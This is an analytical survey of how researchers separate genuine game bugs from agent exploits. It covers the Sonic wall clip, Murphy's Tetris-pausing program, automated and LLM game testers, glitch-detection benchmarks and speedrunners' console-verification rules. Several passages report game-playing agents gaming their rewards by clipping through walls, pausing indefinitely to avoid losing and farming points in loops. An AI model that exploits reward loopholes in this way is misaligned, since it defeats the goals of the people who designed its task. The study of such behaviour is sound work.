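Researchers usually have to use a commercial game's collision code as it is. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) introduced a competition in which agents played levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* that they had not seen in training. The games ran in Gym Retro, the forerunner of Stable Retro. One trained agent learned to slip through a level's walls to move right and get a higher score.

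When an agent moved through a wall in *Sonic*, OpenAI called it an exploit and presented it as an example of how particular reward functions lead to odd behaviour. By the definitions used here it is a glitch, because walls in *Sonic* are there to stop the player. The agent kept doing it because it was rewarded for moving right, but the reward doesn't explain why the wall let it through. A different reward might make the agent take the normal route, but the fault in the wall would remain, and another agent could still use it.

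Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* places the glitch in the game's water zones and gives a slightly different motive. It says OpenAI told the agent to raise its score, which in *Sonic* means defeating enemies and collecting rings as well as finishing quickly. But passing through a wall doesn't defeat enemies or collect rings. OpenAI's version, in which moving right raises the score, makes more sense if the agent was rewarded for distance.

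Neither account settles where the fault is. It is most likely in the original game, which someone could check by trying the same wall on a Sega console, as Sampson did with *Q\*bert*. They would first need to know which level it was. OpenAI made its own levels to test the contestants, and a gap in one of those could be the level designers' mistake.

### Mario, Tetris and the pause button

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games without a neural network. Murphy first plays a game briefly. The program then searches the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that generally went up while he played, and treats increases in those values as progress. It can also combine values in order of importance, which is what "lexicographic" means. With the world number first and the level number second, level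 2-1 ranks above 1-4.

The program then tries short sequences of inputs in an emulator, starting from a saved game. It follows each sequence with about 40 possible continuations and commits to the most promising. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, this search found a quirk in the collisions. Mario bounced off one enemy and up into the feet of another, which should have hurt him. But he had just started to fall, and the game counts any contact during a fall as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him. The stomp gave him a second bounce, which took him to a platform he couldn't otherwise have reached.

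Murphy calls the stomp a bug, and "glitch" seems right, since the designers surely meant Mario to land on enemies from above. It has a different cause from the faults in the invented engine. Shorter steps would not help, because the game checks whether Mario is falling when it should check whether he is higher than the enemy. A ROM patch could add a height check, but it might also remove some badly aimed stomps that have always worked for human players, so not every player would call it an improvement.

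Near the start of level 1-2 in the same game, a ledge with coins leads to a dead end. Mario would collect the coins and then jump against the wall until time ran out. Murphy blamed this partly on counters in memory that constantly rise and on bugs that let the screen scroll slightly without Mario getting anywhere, which the program took for progress. He spent about six weekends on the problem. While writing his paper, he found a mistake in how his program weighted its measures of progress. After he corrected it, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down and finished the level.

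Repairing and rerunning was especially useful here because it showed that the scrolling bugs alone can't have trapped Mario. The ROM was the same as before and still had those bugs. Without the repair, it would have been easy to keep blaming the game.

Murphy's best-known result is an exploit that involves no fault. In *Tetris*, his program stacked the pieces badly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused to avoid losing. It could do this because it built its moves from Murphy's own inputs, and he had pressed Start, which is also the pause button, to get through the menus.

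The simple repair is to forbid Start during play, but Murphy was reluctant to do this because of what happened in *Bubble Bobble*. There the program also paused when things looked bad, once for about a thousand frames. Nothing changed on the screen, but the search kept discarding bad continuations and drawing new ones. Eventually it found a good one, and the program unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. At Murphy's usual rate, the pause gave the search about an hour of extra computing time.

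Murphy suggests letting the program skip a turn, so that it could search for longer without pressing Start. That would keep the useful part of pausing in *Bubble Bobble*. If he also disabled Start once play had begun, the program would have to let the last piece fall in *Tetris*.

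## Controlled tests with known bugs

Nobody could check the vanishing ramps in hide-and-seek or the returning key in *Montezuma's Revenge* against a list of known bugs. People who study game testing can make such a list by planting bugs in a game or collecting bugs that its developers have already documented. They then count how many of these bugs a tester finds and how many of the tester's reports are wrong.

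### The oracle problem

A tester needs a rule for saying that what just happened is wrong. Software engineers call such a rule an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a good one is the oracle problem. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) lists the main rules that automated game testers have used:

- Crash: the game stops working.
- Stuck: the agent can't win.
- Balance: the game is too easy or too hard.
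- Logic: the game reaches an invalid state.
- User experience: something is wrong with the graphics or sound.

A crash is clearly a bug, because no designer wants one. The stuck rule is less reliable, since the agent may just be bad at the game. It would have flagged *Kangaroo*, where agents never left the bottom floor even though the game worked. The logic rule works only if someone specifies in advance which states are invalid. If ChildOfCv's theory about *Q\*bert* is right, the rule "Coily's row is never above 6" would have caught the bug immediately, but only if someone had thought to write it.

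An odd shortcut breaks hardly any of these rules. The game keeps running, and the agent isn't stuck, since it wins sooner than anyone expected. The balance rule might flag the game as too easy, but it would flag a clever route too. Point-farming loops are also hard to classify, because the stuck rule would flag both the blinking pyramid in *Q\*bert* and the boat circling in *CoastRunners*, although only the pyramid involves a known bug.

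*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024), which classifies glitches in old games, notes that games tend to keep running after strange input that other software would reject or crash on. This protects the player's progress but also produces glitches that speedrunners use, and tests that only look for crashes will miss them.

Another option is to compare two versions of a game and treat any unexpected difference as a possible bug. This works well for bugs introduced by an update, but not for bugs in the original release, such as a 1983 cartridge, because there is no earlier version to compare.

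### Agents that look for bugs

An agent trained only to win is a poor tester because it tends to repeat whatever route wins. One that only explores can miss bugs that appear only after the player has completed a difficult task. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combines the two aims by evolving a population of reinforcement learning agents and favouring those that make progress in the game or reach new parts of it.

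*Wuji* studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to design rules for detecting crashes, stuck players, and balance and logic problems. It tested the resulting system on a simple game called Block Maze and two commercial games, L10 and NSH. The system flagged three previously unknown bugs in the commercial games, but relied on the developers to confirm that they were real. This shows that the method can find real bugs, but not what share of them it finds, because nobody knows how many others the games contained.

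In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts built small test levels with deliberate bugs. In one level, they left out a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid, so that a player could pass through. In another, they made five places where a player would get stuck. They compared reinforcement learning agents with scripted characters that navigate using a navigation mesh, a map of where characters are supposed to walk. A scripted character is unlikely to try a wall that its map marks as solid, but a reinforcement learning agent has no such map and will go through the wall if that brings its reward sooner.

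This is probably the closest game testing comes to the case of the agent that slipped through walls in *Sonic*. The agent isn't looking for a bug, and the fault is useful to it. But Bergdahl and colleagues identified the problems from heat maps of the agents' behaviour, already knowing which bugs they had planted. That is good enough for identifying a missing wall. If the heat map had shown agents climbing over a low fence, someone who didn't know which bugs were planted would have had to work out whether the designers meant the fence to be climbable.

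#### Testers that can read the quest

A language model can read what a quest asks for and compare that with what happens. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this ability in their system TITAN, described in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*. They tested it on 20 tasks from two commercial online role-playing games, with bugs the developers had already documented. None of the testers knew there were bugs.

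TITAN reports crashes, actions that take far longer than usual, and tasks that seem impossible to finish. After 20 actions without progress, it reviews its recent moves and screenshots and tries something else. If it is still stuck, it reports a possible bug, which people can then review. Wang and colleagues compared TITAN with their own version of Wuji, with ReAct, a general language-model agent, and with three professional testers who were new to these games.

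In the first game, TITAN found nine bugs, Wuji and ReAct found five each, and the human testers found two. The humans finished every task, so a lack of skill doesn't explain their low total. Wang and colleagues say the testers concentrated on completing tasks efficiently, which gives a player little reason to stray into situations that trigger bugs.

Wang and colleagues report nine bugs in total, but their detection rates of 82, 45.5 and 18 percent fit nine, five and two bugs out of 11. Two of their tables also differ on the second game. In one, Wuji found four bugs, ReAct two and the humans three, while in the other they found two, five and one respectively. TITAN found six in both, so it led either way, but the order of the others is unclear.

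Of the 15 bugs TITAN found, 11 were crashes. The most relevant bug was in a quest that asked the player to defeat six enemies but sometimes counted as complete after five. It didn't crash the game or leave anyone stuck. An agent trained to finish quests quickly could learn to exploit this bug, and its results would look like skill. TITAN could detect the bug because the quest description stated how many enemies to defeat. Human testers sometimes moved on without noticing it.

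#### Two tests with an answer key

In *GBQA*, Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026) used a team of language-model agents to build 30 small games with bugs in them. During construction, a testing agent reported suspected bugs, and three professional quality assurance engineers checked all 378 reports. With strong agreement, the engineers accepted 124 reports and rejected the other 254, about two-thirds of the total, as wrong.

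The 124 accepted bugs were then used to test other models. The best of these, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, found 60 when it had the design documents and source code, and 44 when it could only play the game. Knowing what the designers wanted probably helped, but the code may have helped just as much. Both results may overstate the model's ability to find bugs, because the list comes from an earlier agent's reports and probably leaves out some bugs that are harder to find.

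Jiang and colleagues don't score false alarms. They argue that a missed bug may reach players, while a reviewer can easily throw out a bad report. That is reasonable for a studio, but a researcher who throws out a real strategy as a bug loses the discovery.

The newest test, by Maniar and Banatt (2026) in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, does count false alarms. They ran it at Riot Games in an unpublished role-playing game, so no model could have read about its quests beforehand. They made 48 groups of quests, each in a clean version and a version with one planted bug. Of the 48 bugs, 37 break the game, for example by putting an essential object out of reach. The other 11 are design concerns, such as misleading directions or a quest log that spoils a twist.

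Each agent was told only who gives the quest and where to start, and had no access to the code. A separate language model judged its reports using the answer key, the game's code and a full record of the play. The judge also accepted reports of real bugs that nobody had planted.

| Model | Planted bugs found, of 48 | Reports | Reports judged false | Distinct unplanted bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
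| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 36 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 74 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 67 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 56 | 6 | 10 |

The best models found about 65 percent of the planted bugs with few false reports. The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table, because Astra and Argon had 45 minutes for each quest and the other two models had 30. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the reports, including its own.

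*Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) quotes a practitioner's complaint about tests with planted bugs: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". Researchers plant bugs to measure how many a tester misses. The unplanted bugs in the last column partly answer the complaint, because they show that the same agents can also find new bugs.

An agent can reach a bug without treating it as one. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a similar test for web applications, four agents saw the same failure in one task, but only two treated it as a bug. A game-playing agent may likewise use a glitch without reporting it.

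### Judging pictures and video

Other researchers test whether a model can recognise faults in images of games played by someone else. They mostly use "glitch" for any visible fault, including ones that would never help a player.

Early systems learned what a game normally looks like and flagged anything different. *World of Bugs* (2022) provides a 3D environment with planted bugs for this purpose. According to *Automatic Bug Detection in Games using LSTM Networks* (2023), the detector in *World of Bugs* was an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses each picture and then rebuilds it. Such networks usually rebuild familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests a bug. Accuracy varied across the ten kinds of bug. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026) describes its team's earlier work, which also treats departures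 from normal play as bugs.

Flagging departures from normal play as bugs is risky when judging new strategies, because new strategies also depart from normal play. Ordinary games of *Breakout* might not include the ball bouncing above the bricks, so a detector trained on them could flag tunneling through the bricks as a bug.

Vision-language models can draw on general knowledge of games. In *GlitchBench* (2023), Taesiri and colleagues showed them single screenshots, after checking that each fault was visible without the surrounding video. The best model at the time, GPT-4V, averaged 40.8 percent across four groups of faults, but only 30.3 percent on faults in animation and poses. The same group's VideoGameQA-Bench (2025) has nine tasks, from finding faults to writing bug reports. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that models did better at recognising glitches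 than at visual regression, or checking whether a new version of a game still looks right. The best accuracy on visual regression was 45.2 percent.

#### Strange but normal

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding*, ask models to separate glitches from events that are unusual but valid. Their benchmark, VideoGlitchBench, has 5,238 short videos from 120 games, taken from a Reddit forum where players share glitches and strange moments. GPT-4o drafted a description of each glitch using the players' comments. Human annotators then watched the video, corrected the description and marked when the glitch began and ended.

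In *Human: Fall Flat*, a game whose characters are deliberately floppy, a model reported the bending limbs as a fault and missed the real one, a crane whose parts were disappearing. Zheng and colleagues reduced such mistakes with a debate between three roles, all played by a language model. One argues that the event is a glitch, another looks for an explanation other than a glitch, and the third decides.

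One model's precision, which wrong reports lower, was 34.55 percent with the full system and 28.94 percent without the debate. The scoring gives partial credit for similar descriptions, so precision isn't exactly the share of reports that were right. The highest combined score for precision and detection was 40.45 percent, compared with 26.01 percent for the best model without the system. The models tested were all from earlier generations, and newer ones may do better.

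#### The value of a clean picture

Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) changed the code of a demonstration shooting game to switch five kinds of visual fault on and off, which makes the labels in *RefGlitch-Bench* more reliable. The faults were missing objects, objects passing through each other, floating objects, corrupted surfaces and wrong lighting. Two annotators chose 500 frames with a visible fault and 500 without, and paired each with a clean frame from the same video.

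GPT-5 found 34 percent of the faults when it saw only the test frame and 64 percent when it also saw a clean frame for comparison. In one case, it noticed that a robot was missing an arm only after seeing a picture of the robot with both arms. Detection fell to 48 percent when an automatic rule chose the comparison frame from earlier in the video.

Yu and colleagues don't give false alarm rates, but their figures imply them. With the clean frame, GPT-5 found 320 of the 500 faults, and 87 percent of its alarms were right. It therefore raised about 368 alarms, of which about 48 were false, giving a false alarm rate of about 10 percent on the 500 clean frames. Gemini 3 Flash found 98 percent of the faults with a clean frame, but the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 71 percent. It treated most differences between two pictures as faults.

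Results on real game-testing footage are also modest. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, 2026) used 19,738 frames from 41 hours of industry game-testing video. With a single prompt, only half of the model's alarms were correct.

### When real bugs are rare

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how common bugs are among the behaviours it examines. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 odd behaviours, and bugs cause 10 of them. A detector flags 90 percent of the bugs, but also flags 10 percent of the rest by mistake. It therefore flags 9 bugs and 99 of the other 990 behaviours, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or 1 in 12, are correct.

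In general, if *b* is the share of behaviours that involve a bug, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to the invented detector and to the two models that Yu and colleagues tested with a clean frame.

| Detector | 1 bug in 2 | 1 bug in 3 | 1 bug in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: finds 90%, false alarms 10% | 90% | 82% | 8% |
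| GPT-5: finds 64%, false alarms 10% | 87% | 77% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: finds 98%, false alarms 71% | 58% | 41% | 1% |

The first column matches RefGlitch-Bench, where half the frames contain a fault. The second is close to the situation of Jiang and colleagues' engineers, who checked reports from an agent that had already picked out suspicious behaviour. Nobody knows which column applies to surprising scores in research. If bugs are rare among them, most of the bugs reported by a detector with a high benchmark score could be false alarms.

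A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Running the 108 alarms through another detector with the same error rates would leave about 8 real bugs and 10 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. Showing the same video to the same model again is hardly independent, because whatever caused its first mistake will probably cause it again. Replaying the behaviour on a console or reading the code adds a different kind of evidence.

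Wang and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 30 percent for TITAN but don't define it, which makes the figure easy to misread. If it means that 30 percent of TITAN's bug reports were wrong, then 70 percent were right. If it means that TITAN wrongly flagged 30 percent of normal behaviours, then fewer than 3 percent of its reports would be right, assuming that 1 behaviour in 100 is a bug and that TITAN detects 82 percent of bugs. The first meaning seems more likely, because they call the rate low in practice.

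Maniar and Banatt make clear that their figures give the share of reports that were false. They point out that this isn't a false positive rate, because nobody counted the normal events that the agents correctly ignored. Their test planted a bug in every second trial, so their low figures can't be applied to a game where bugs are much rarer.

### No strategies in the answer keys

These tests provide quite a lot of evidence about detecting crashes, blocked quests and visual faults. None of them includes legitimate new strategies, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge can tell such a strategy from a glitch. For example, a model could get full marks on all of them and still mistake the tunnel strategy in *Breakout* for a bug.

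VideoGlitchBench comes closest, but the valid events that Zheng and colleagues describe, such as floppy limbs and scripted animations, aren't ways of winning a game. The labels also come from players' comments and annotators' judgement, not from designers or code. If players had mistaken an intended mechanic for a fault, the annotators might well have agreed. The "designer" in the debate is a language model playing that role, so its answers are guesses about what the real designer intended.

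*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* has a category, "Correct But Surprising Behavior", for cases where a game handles a strange situation in an odd but correct way. A test for surprising scores would need many such examples, and they would have to help the player as much as the bugs do. Otherwise a judge could do well by calling every large gain a bug.

Such a test could extend Maniar and Banatt's pairs of clean and faulty quests. In one version of a level, the designers would leave a gap in a fence to reward curious players. In the other, the fence would look the same, but its collision mesh would be missing at that point by mistake. Agents trained to reach the exit would use both gaps and save the same amount of time.

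The researchers would then ask judges which gap was a bug. Some judges would see only the video, some would also get the design documents, and some would also get the code. If the two versions looked identical on screen, the judges with only the video could do no better than chance, and the other groups' scores would show how much the design documents and the code helped. The game would have to be unpublished, as Maniar and Banatt's was, because a model may already have read about the bugs in a published game, such as the blinking pyramid in *Q\*bert*.

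## Replaying inputs on real consoles: the tool-assisted speedrunners' rule

People who make tool-assisted speedruns (TAS) work in emulators and produce events that no player has seen. Like Atari researchers, they have no answer key to show whether the game or the emulator caused an event. Their rule about which events count includes a check on real hardware, and Atari researchers could copy most of it.

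### How a TAS is made

A TAS is a file of controller inputs, usually one for each frame. The author plays the game in an emulator, slowly or one frame at a time, and often saves the game's state. If a jump goes wrong, the author restores a saved state and tries different inputs, which replace the old ones in the file. After thousands of corrections, the file contains the inputs for a complete playthrough, without the failed attempts.

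Go-Explore searched *Montezuma's Revenge* in much the same way, and both methods reach situations that ordinary play almost never produces.

Viewers can't tell from a finished video how it was made. Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* describes a 2003 video in which someone called Morimoto finished *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 11 minutes without dying. The picture was so rough that casual viewers could hardly tell it came from an emulator rather than a real Nintendo console.

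### Emulator bugs out, game bugs in

TASVideos, a website that judges and publishes tool-assisted speedruns, bars techniques that are possible only because of emulation bugs. Speedrunners may use bugs in the game itself, except in the separate glitchless category. They may even choose an old version of a game to use a glitch that its developers later removed. For most runs, a trick is therefore allowed if the fault is in the game, regardless of what the designers intended.

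In its score attack category, where authors aim for the highest score while otherwise finishing as fast as possible, TASVideos also forbids endless scoring loops that delay the finish. The *CoastRunners* boat, an agent that farmed points, would presumably have broken this rule.

TASVideos gave its reason for barring emulator bugs in an older set of rules, which it replaced on 27 November 2021 and keeps as an archive. The aim was to show "what could theoretically be done on a real console". The site told authors who were unsure about a bug to try it on a console or on a different emulator, preferably a more accurate one.

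The current rules keep the ban but don't require a console test. Under these rules, authors should match the console as closely as possible and avoid anything known to result from an emulation bug. If a published run turns out to contain such a bug, a slower run without it replaces the published one. Judges can't act on a bug that nobody has identified, so a run that contains one can stay published for years before it is replaced.

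Speedrunners sometimes apply the rule to their own runs. One withdrew a run of *Super 3D Portals 6*, an amateur Atari 2600 game, from TASVideos until someone could establish whether its glitches were emulation bugs.

The ban lets an author use an inaccurate emulator as long as they don't exploit the inaccuracy. TASVideos's conditions for accepting a new emulator allow small differences in loading times and in lag, the frames during which a busy console falls behind.

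### What the other conditions exclude

Several other conditions remove causes that someone could mistake for a game bug.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A good copy of the ROM, preferably with a checksum | Glitches caused by copying errors or by someone's changes to the program |
| Starting memory that a real console could have | Behaviour that depends on values no console would contain |
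| Normal emulator settings and an unmodified BIOS (the console's built-in start-up program) | Advantages that no real console offers |
| A start from power-on, not from an emulator's saved state | Edited memory, or a situation that play can't reach |
| An official release of the emulator | Results that nobody else can reproduce |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single byte of the file almost always changes the code. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same ROM by comparing checksums, without sending each other the file.

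The rule on settings is mostly about speed. European consoles ran at 50 frames a second and American ones at 60, so a European game forced to run at the American rate would play 20 percent faster.

A console's memory holds unpredictable values when it is switched on, and some games read those values before setting them. NESdev Wiki gives the example of *Huang Di*, a Nintendo game that checks one such byte to decide whether its cheat mode is on. If the byte is zero, the player can keep jumping in midair. Many emulators fill the memory with zeros at the start, so an agent trained in one of them could use the cheat in every run. The midair jumps would look like an emulator bug, but the fault is in the game's code, and on a console they would be possible only when that byte happened to be zero.

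TASVideos accepts an unusual starting memory only if the author proves that a real console could have it. According to a list a user posted there in 2019, only a run of *Cheetahmen II* had passed this test, after the run's author provided footage from a real console. Judges had rejected runs of three other games because their authors chose the starting memory arbitrarily.

Some runs begin with data saved on the cartridge, such as a finished game that unlocks a new mode. For these, the author must supply a second input file that starts from power-on and creates the saved data.

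### From the emulator to the console

Console verification means playing the file back on the original hardware. According to TASVideos' current guide, it works roughly like this:

1. Someone plays the run in the emulator while a script writes out the inputs in the form that the hardware needs.
2. They connect a replay device to the console. This is a small circuit that imitates a controller.
3. They start the console and the replay. The device usually supplies the next input each time the game reads the controller.
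4. They watch whether the game does what it did in the emulator.

The script is necessary because most emulators store one input per frame, while a game may read the controller several times in a frame or not at all. If the device moved on to the next input at every reading, it would soon send inputs too early. An older TASVideos guide describes a common fix for the Nintendo Entertainment System, in which the device repeats the same input for any further readings within 8 milliseconds, about half a frame.

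Small timing errors in the emulator can also ruin a replay. If the emulator loads a room in 20 frames but the console takes 21, and the game reads the controller throughout, every later input arrives one frame too early. A jump meant for the very edge of a platform starts slightly short of it, the character falls, and the device keeps sending inputs for a part of the level the character never reaches.

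Nintendo 64 runs are especially hard to verify because emulators have reproduced that console's timing poorly. *Super Mario 64* is an exception because it reads the controller once per cycle of its own logic, however long the console takes to draw the picture, so the replay device stays in sync. One contributor to the TASVideos forum discussion *Console Verification R & D* judges that replay devices are well ahead of the emulators in most cases.

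### One frame in *Sonic Advance*

Some runs work on a console only after small changes. In *Clarification on Console Verification flag requirements*, the publisher EZGames69 describes two such runs and asks whether they should count as verified. The *Sonic Advance* run needed one extra frame. The *Super Mario Advance 4* run needed ten, all in places where the console took longer to load than the emulator.

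*Super Mario Advance 4* also needed a cut of about 500 frames, because the game creates a save file near the start and the time this takes varies. Another member, RetroEdit, explained that the delay differs between cartridges and can change as a cartridge ages. No emulator could predict the right number of frames for every copy of the game.

Alyosha, who programs emulators, thought neither run should count. He argued that anyone who has to edit the file has verified a different file, and that the emulator should be corrected instead. EZGames69 replied that the purpose is to test the gameplay, not the emulator's loading times. Samsara, a site administrator, would accept an added blank frame but not a changed button press.

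Samsara's standard is sensible for tracing a glitch. Adding a blank frame on a loading screen gives the player no new abilities, so if the glitch then appears on the console, the emulator didn't cause it. Alyosha's stricter standard suits testing whether the emulator reproduces the console's timing, since even one missing frame shows that it doesn't. A frame added in the middle of a glitch that depends on exact timing is harder to judge, because the edit itself might be what makes the glitch work.

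People who make such changes should record every departure from the original file, including which console they used, as dwangoAC, who runs the TASBot replay project, argued in the same discussion. He owns several unmodified Super Nintendos, and some suit particular runs better than others.

### When the emulator was wrong

Replaying a run of *Daiku no Gen-san*, a Game Boy game, on a console exposed an emulator error. Alyosha reports in *Console De-Verified* that the character failed to finish the level in the emulator but finished it on the console every time. He made an equivalent run in a second emulator, and it matched the first down to the processor cycle.

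Both emulators mishandled the timing of a scrolling picture when a moving object was at a particular horizontal position. New test ROMs, small programs that each exercise one feature of the hardware, confirmed how the console behaves. Two emulators can therefore share a mistake, which weakens the advice to try a doubtful bug on another emulator.

#### A submarine one pixel out

An Atari 2600 case is closer to the researchers' problem because it involves a point-farming loop. In *Submission #4310*, morningpee (2014) reached the maximum score of 999,999 in *Seaquest* by colliding with an enemy submarine in a special way. Normally the enemy disappears at once and the player's submarine disappears 35 frames later. In this run the enemy stayed, which kept the player alive, and the game awarded points on every frame of contact.

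On level *n*, up to level 8, each frame was worth 10 + 10*n* points. Level 8 therefore gave 90 points a frame, and the full score took

999,999 / 90 ≈ 11,111 frames

or about three minutes. Reaching a higher level takes time but raises the rate, and morningpee calculated that level 8 was the best place to start.

About three years later, Alyosha tried to repeat the trick in a newer version of the same emulator, BizHawk, and couldn't. He explained in *Seaquest*, a forum discussion begun by morningpee, that the old version drew the enemy submarine one pixel too far to the left. The newer BizHawk and Stella, the ALE's emulator, both drew it in the correct position. When he moved the submarine one pixel to the left, the trick became possible again.

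That experiment is good evidence about what the trick depends on. But unless BizHawk and Stella have the position right, it doesn't show that the console disallows the trick, and two emulators can agree and be wrong, as with *Daiku no Gen-san*. Lobsterzelda (2021) writes in *Submission #7064* that the trick also failed on a physical console. Alyosha's posts in the *Seaquest* discussion don't describe such a test, only a lack of evidence that the trick works on a console.

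Lobsterzelda replaced the run with one that plays 90 levels properly and reaches the same score in 17 minutes and 2 seconds. The old run reached it in about 4 minutes and 39 seconds, although its last input came after 1 minute and 40 seconds. TASVideos accepted the slower run, as its rule requires.

An agent trained in the faulty BizHawk emulator could have learned this loop and earned a very high score. Nothing on screen would have shown that the emulator was the cause, and inspecting the *Seaquest* ROM would have revealed no bug.

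#### When the run fails but the glitch is real

A glitch can be real even if a replay of it fails. In *Impossible TASes*, Alyosha examined a *Mega Man* run that used a glitch at the start of Ice Man's stage. The game switches to a different section of its ROM and then records the switch. If the console interrupts the program between those two steps, the game later returns to the wrong section. In the emulator used to make the run, the interruption came at the right moment. In BizHawk it came two instructions too early, and the run failed, as it did on a console.

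Alyosha then got the glitch to work in BizHawk and in Mesen, another accurate emulator, by setting it up differently. The original inputs depended on the old emulator's timing, but the glitch apparently didn't. The same could be true of a glitch an agent finds, so a researcher whose replay fails should try nearby inputs before concluding that the glitch is an emulator bug.

Other failures in *Console De-Verified* had nothing to do with the way the emulator ran the game:

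- In *The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons*, Link walked over a pit in the emulator and fell into it on the console. The cause was incorrect values in memory at the start.
- A run of *The Humans* failed because the script that converted the inputs got their timing wrong.

Repeating the replay helps to separate these causes. When a long run of *Super Mario Kart* failed on the console, Alyosha suspected the emulator. The console's sound chip can drift out of time with the main processor, but such drift would usually have stopped the run sooner. He made a shorter run of only the cup in which the first had failed, and it failed on the same track. Drift should cause failures at varying points, so repeated failures in the same place suggest that the emulator is at fault.

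### What an Atari laboratory would have to record

Glen Sampson repeated the *Q\*bert* bug by hand, which was possible because it needed only a known route and a short pause. Many of the things agents do are too fast or too long for that. For an outsider to replay them, a laboratory would have to keep:

- a checksum of the ROM
- the version of the ALE and of the emulator inside it, with all settings
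- the random seed and the contents of memory at the start
- every input that the emulator received, frame by frame from power-on or reset, including any that the wrapper pressed before the agent's first move
- the reward on each frame

The emulator's version matters even for a console as simple as the 2600. BizHawk 1.11.6 incorrectly emulated the chip containing the console's timer, and Alyosha found that an Atari run made in that version failed on the first level in a later build. TASVideos asks emulator developers to keep old releases available for as long as possible, partly so people can still replay old runs.

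Saving the trained network isn't enough to reproduce a game without the inputs. Another computer might round a number differently, which might make the network choose a different action on one frame, and the rest of the game would change. The inputs also take little space. Each of the 18 possible actions fits in a byte, so a *Q\*bert* episode of 100,000 frames takes about 100 kilobytes. Even the 28.7-hour game of *Montezuma's Revenge* that Ecoffet and colleagues recorded would need only about 6 megabytes.

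The ALE makes most of this possible. A few lines of code in the wrapper could record every action, and with sticky actions off, the same inputs from the same start should produce the same game. With sticky actions on, the emulator doesn't always receive the action the agent chose. If the agent chooses left and the ALE repeats right, a replay of the agent's choices would press left and go wrong from that frame onwards. One solution is to turn off the ALE's sticky actions and have the laboratory's own code repeat inputs at random, frame by frame, and record the inputs it sends.

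Someone replaying an agent's inputs on a real console would need to know what was in memory at power-on. The ALE supplies the console's 128 bytes of memory with each frame, so a laboratory can easily save what was there when the agent took over, but this may differ from what was there at power-on.

The remaining step is to export the inputs from the ALE. TASVideos' current guide lists a script for converting Atari 2600 runs from BizHawk but none for the ALE, so someone would first have to convert the laboratory's log into a BizHawk file. This would be useful even without a console, because BizHawk has its own Atari emulator. If the behaviour appeared in the ALE but not in BizHawk, the researcher could compare the 128 bytes of RAM in both, frame by frame, to find where they first differ.

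A console test would then settle which emulator was right. Replay devices for the Atari 2600 exist, but some tests don't need one. dwangoAC once helped to resolve a disagreement over Atari 2600 emulation by pressing the console's select and reset switches quickly after turning it on. A short test game ended in a loss on the then-current version of BizHawk, but in a win on both a corrected version and the console.

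Replaying the log on a console would also check the wrapper. The score on the television comes straight from the ROM, so the laboratory could compare it with the logged rewards. In *Asterix*, the score on screen would have gone back to zero, and the log would have shown a penalty of about a million points on the same frame.

Replaying inputs on a real console could answer several questions about *Montezuma's Revenge*, including whether the last-life fault occurs in the original game and whether the middle-room bug is in the ROM. Go-Explore's stored routes would be fairly easy to convert, but Mhammedi and Cohan's search would first have to start recording its inputs.

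## Glitched and glitchless categories, and what they offer researchers

A console replay can show that a fault is in the game, but not whether a result that depends on it should count. Speedrunners avoid much of this argument by keeping separate records for any% and glitchless runs.

Glitched and glitchless records for the same game can be very far apart. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, the human any% record in April 2023 was under four minutes, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion of The Legend of Zelda*. *Submission #8036* (SwordlessLink, 2023) gives a human glitchless record of over two hours, and *Submission #8267* (SwordlessLink, 2023) gives a record of over three and a half hours in a stricter glitchless category. The table compares these with the tool-assisted runs on TASVideos.

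| Category | Human record, first half of 2023 | Tool-assisted run |
|---|---|---|
| Any% ("game end glitch" on TASVideos) | 3:52 | 6:37 |
| Glitchless Any% | 2:12:14 | 2:03:42 |
| Glitchless All Main Quests | 3:36:05 | 3:26:39 |

The human any% run looks faster than the tool-assisted one mainly because TASVideos starts timing when the console powers on. In SwordlessLink's first run, Link doesn't move until frame 11,099, about 3 minutes and 5 seconds in. If the game end glitch run has a similar opening, it takes about 3 minutes and 32 seconds from Link's first movement.

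Most of what players know about the game would be useless in competition without the second and third rows. MediaCommons' *The Life and Death of Ocarina of Time Speedrunning* describes how the discovery of the wrong warp, a glitch that sends Link to a place the designers didn't intend, changed the fastest run. The run became "twenty percent collecting chickens" and skipped more than 12 years of discoveries.

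### Voting on what a glitch is

ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* encourages runners to use glitches unless a category bans them by name, so a glitchless category needs explicit rules. *All Dungeons and Glitchless added to Ocarina of Time leaderboards*, the site's announcement of one such category, describes a solid set of rules as "incredibly difficult" to produce, so players voted on a list.

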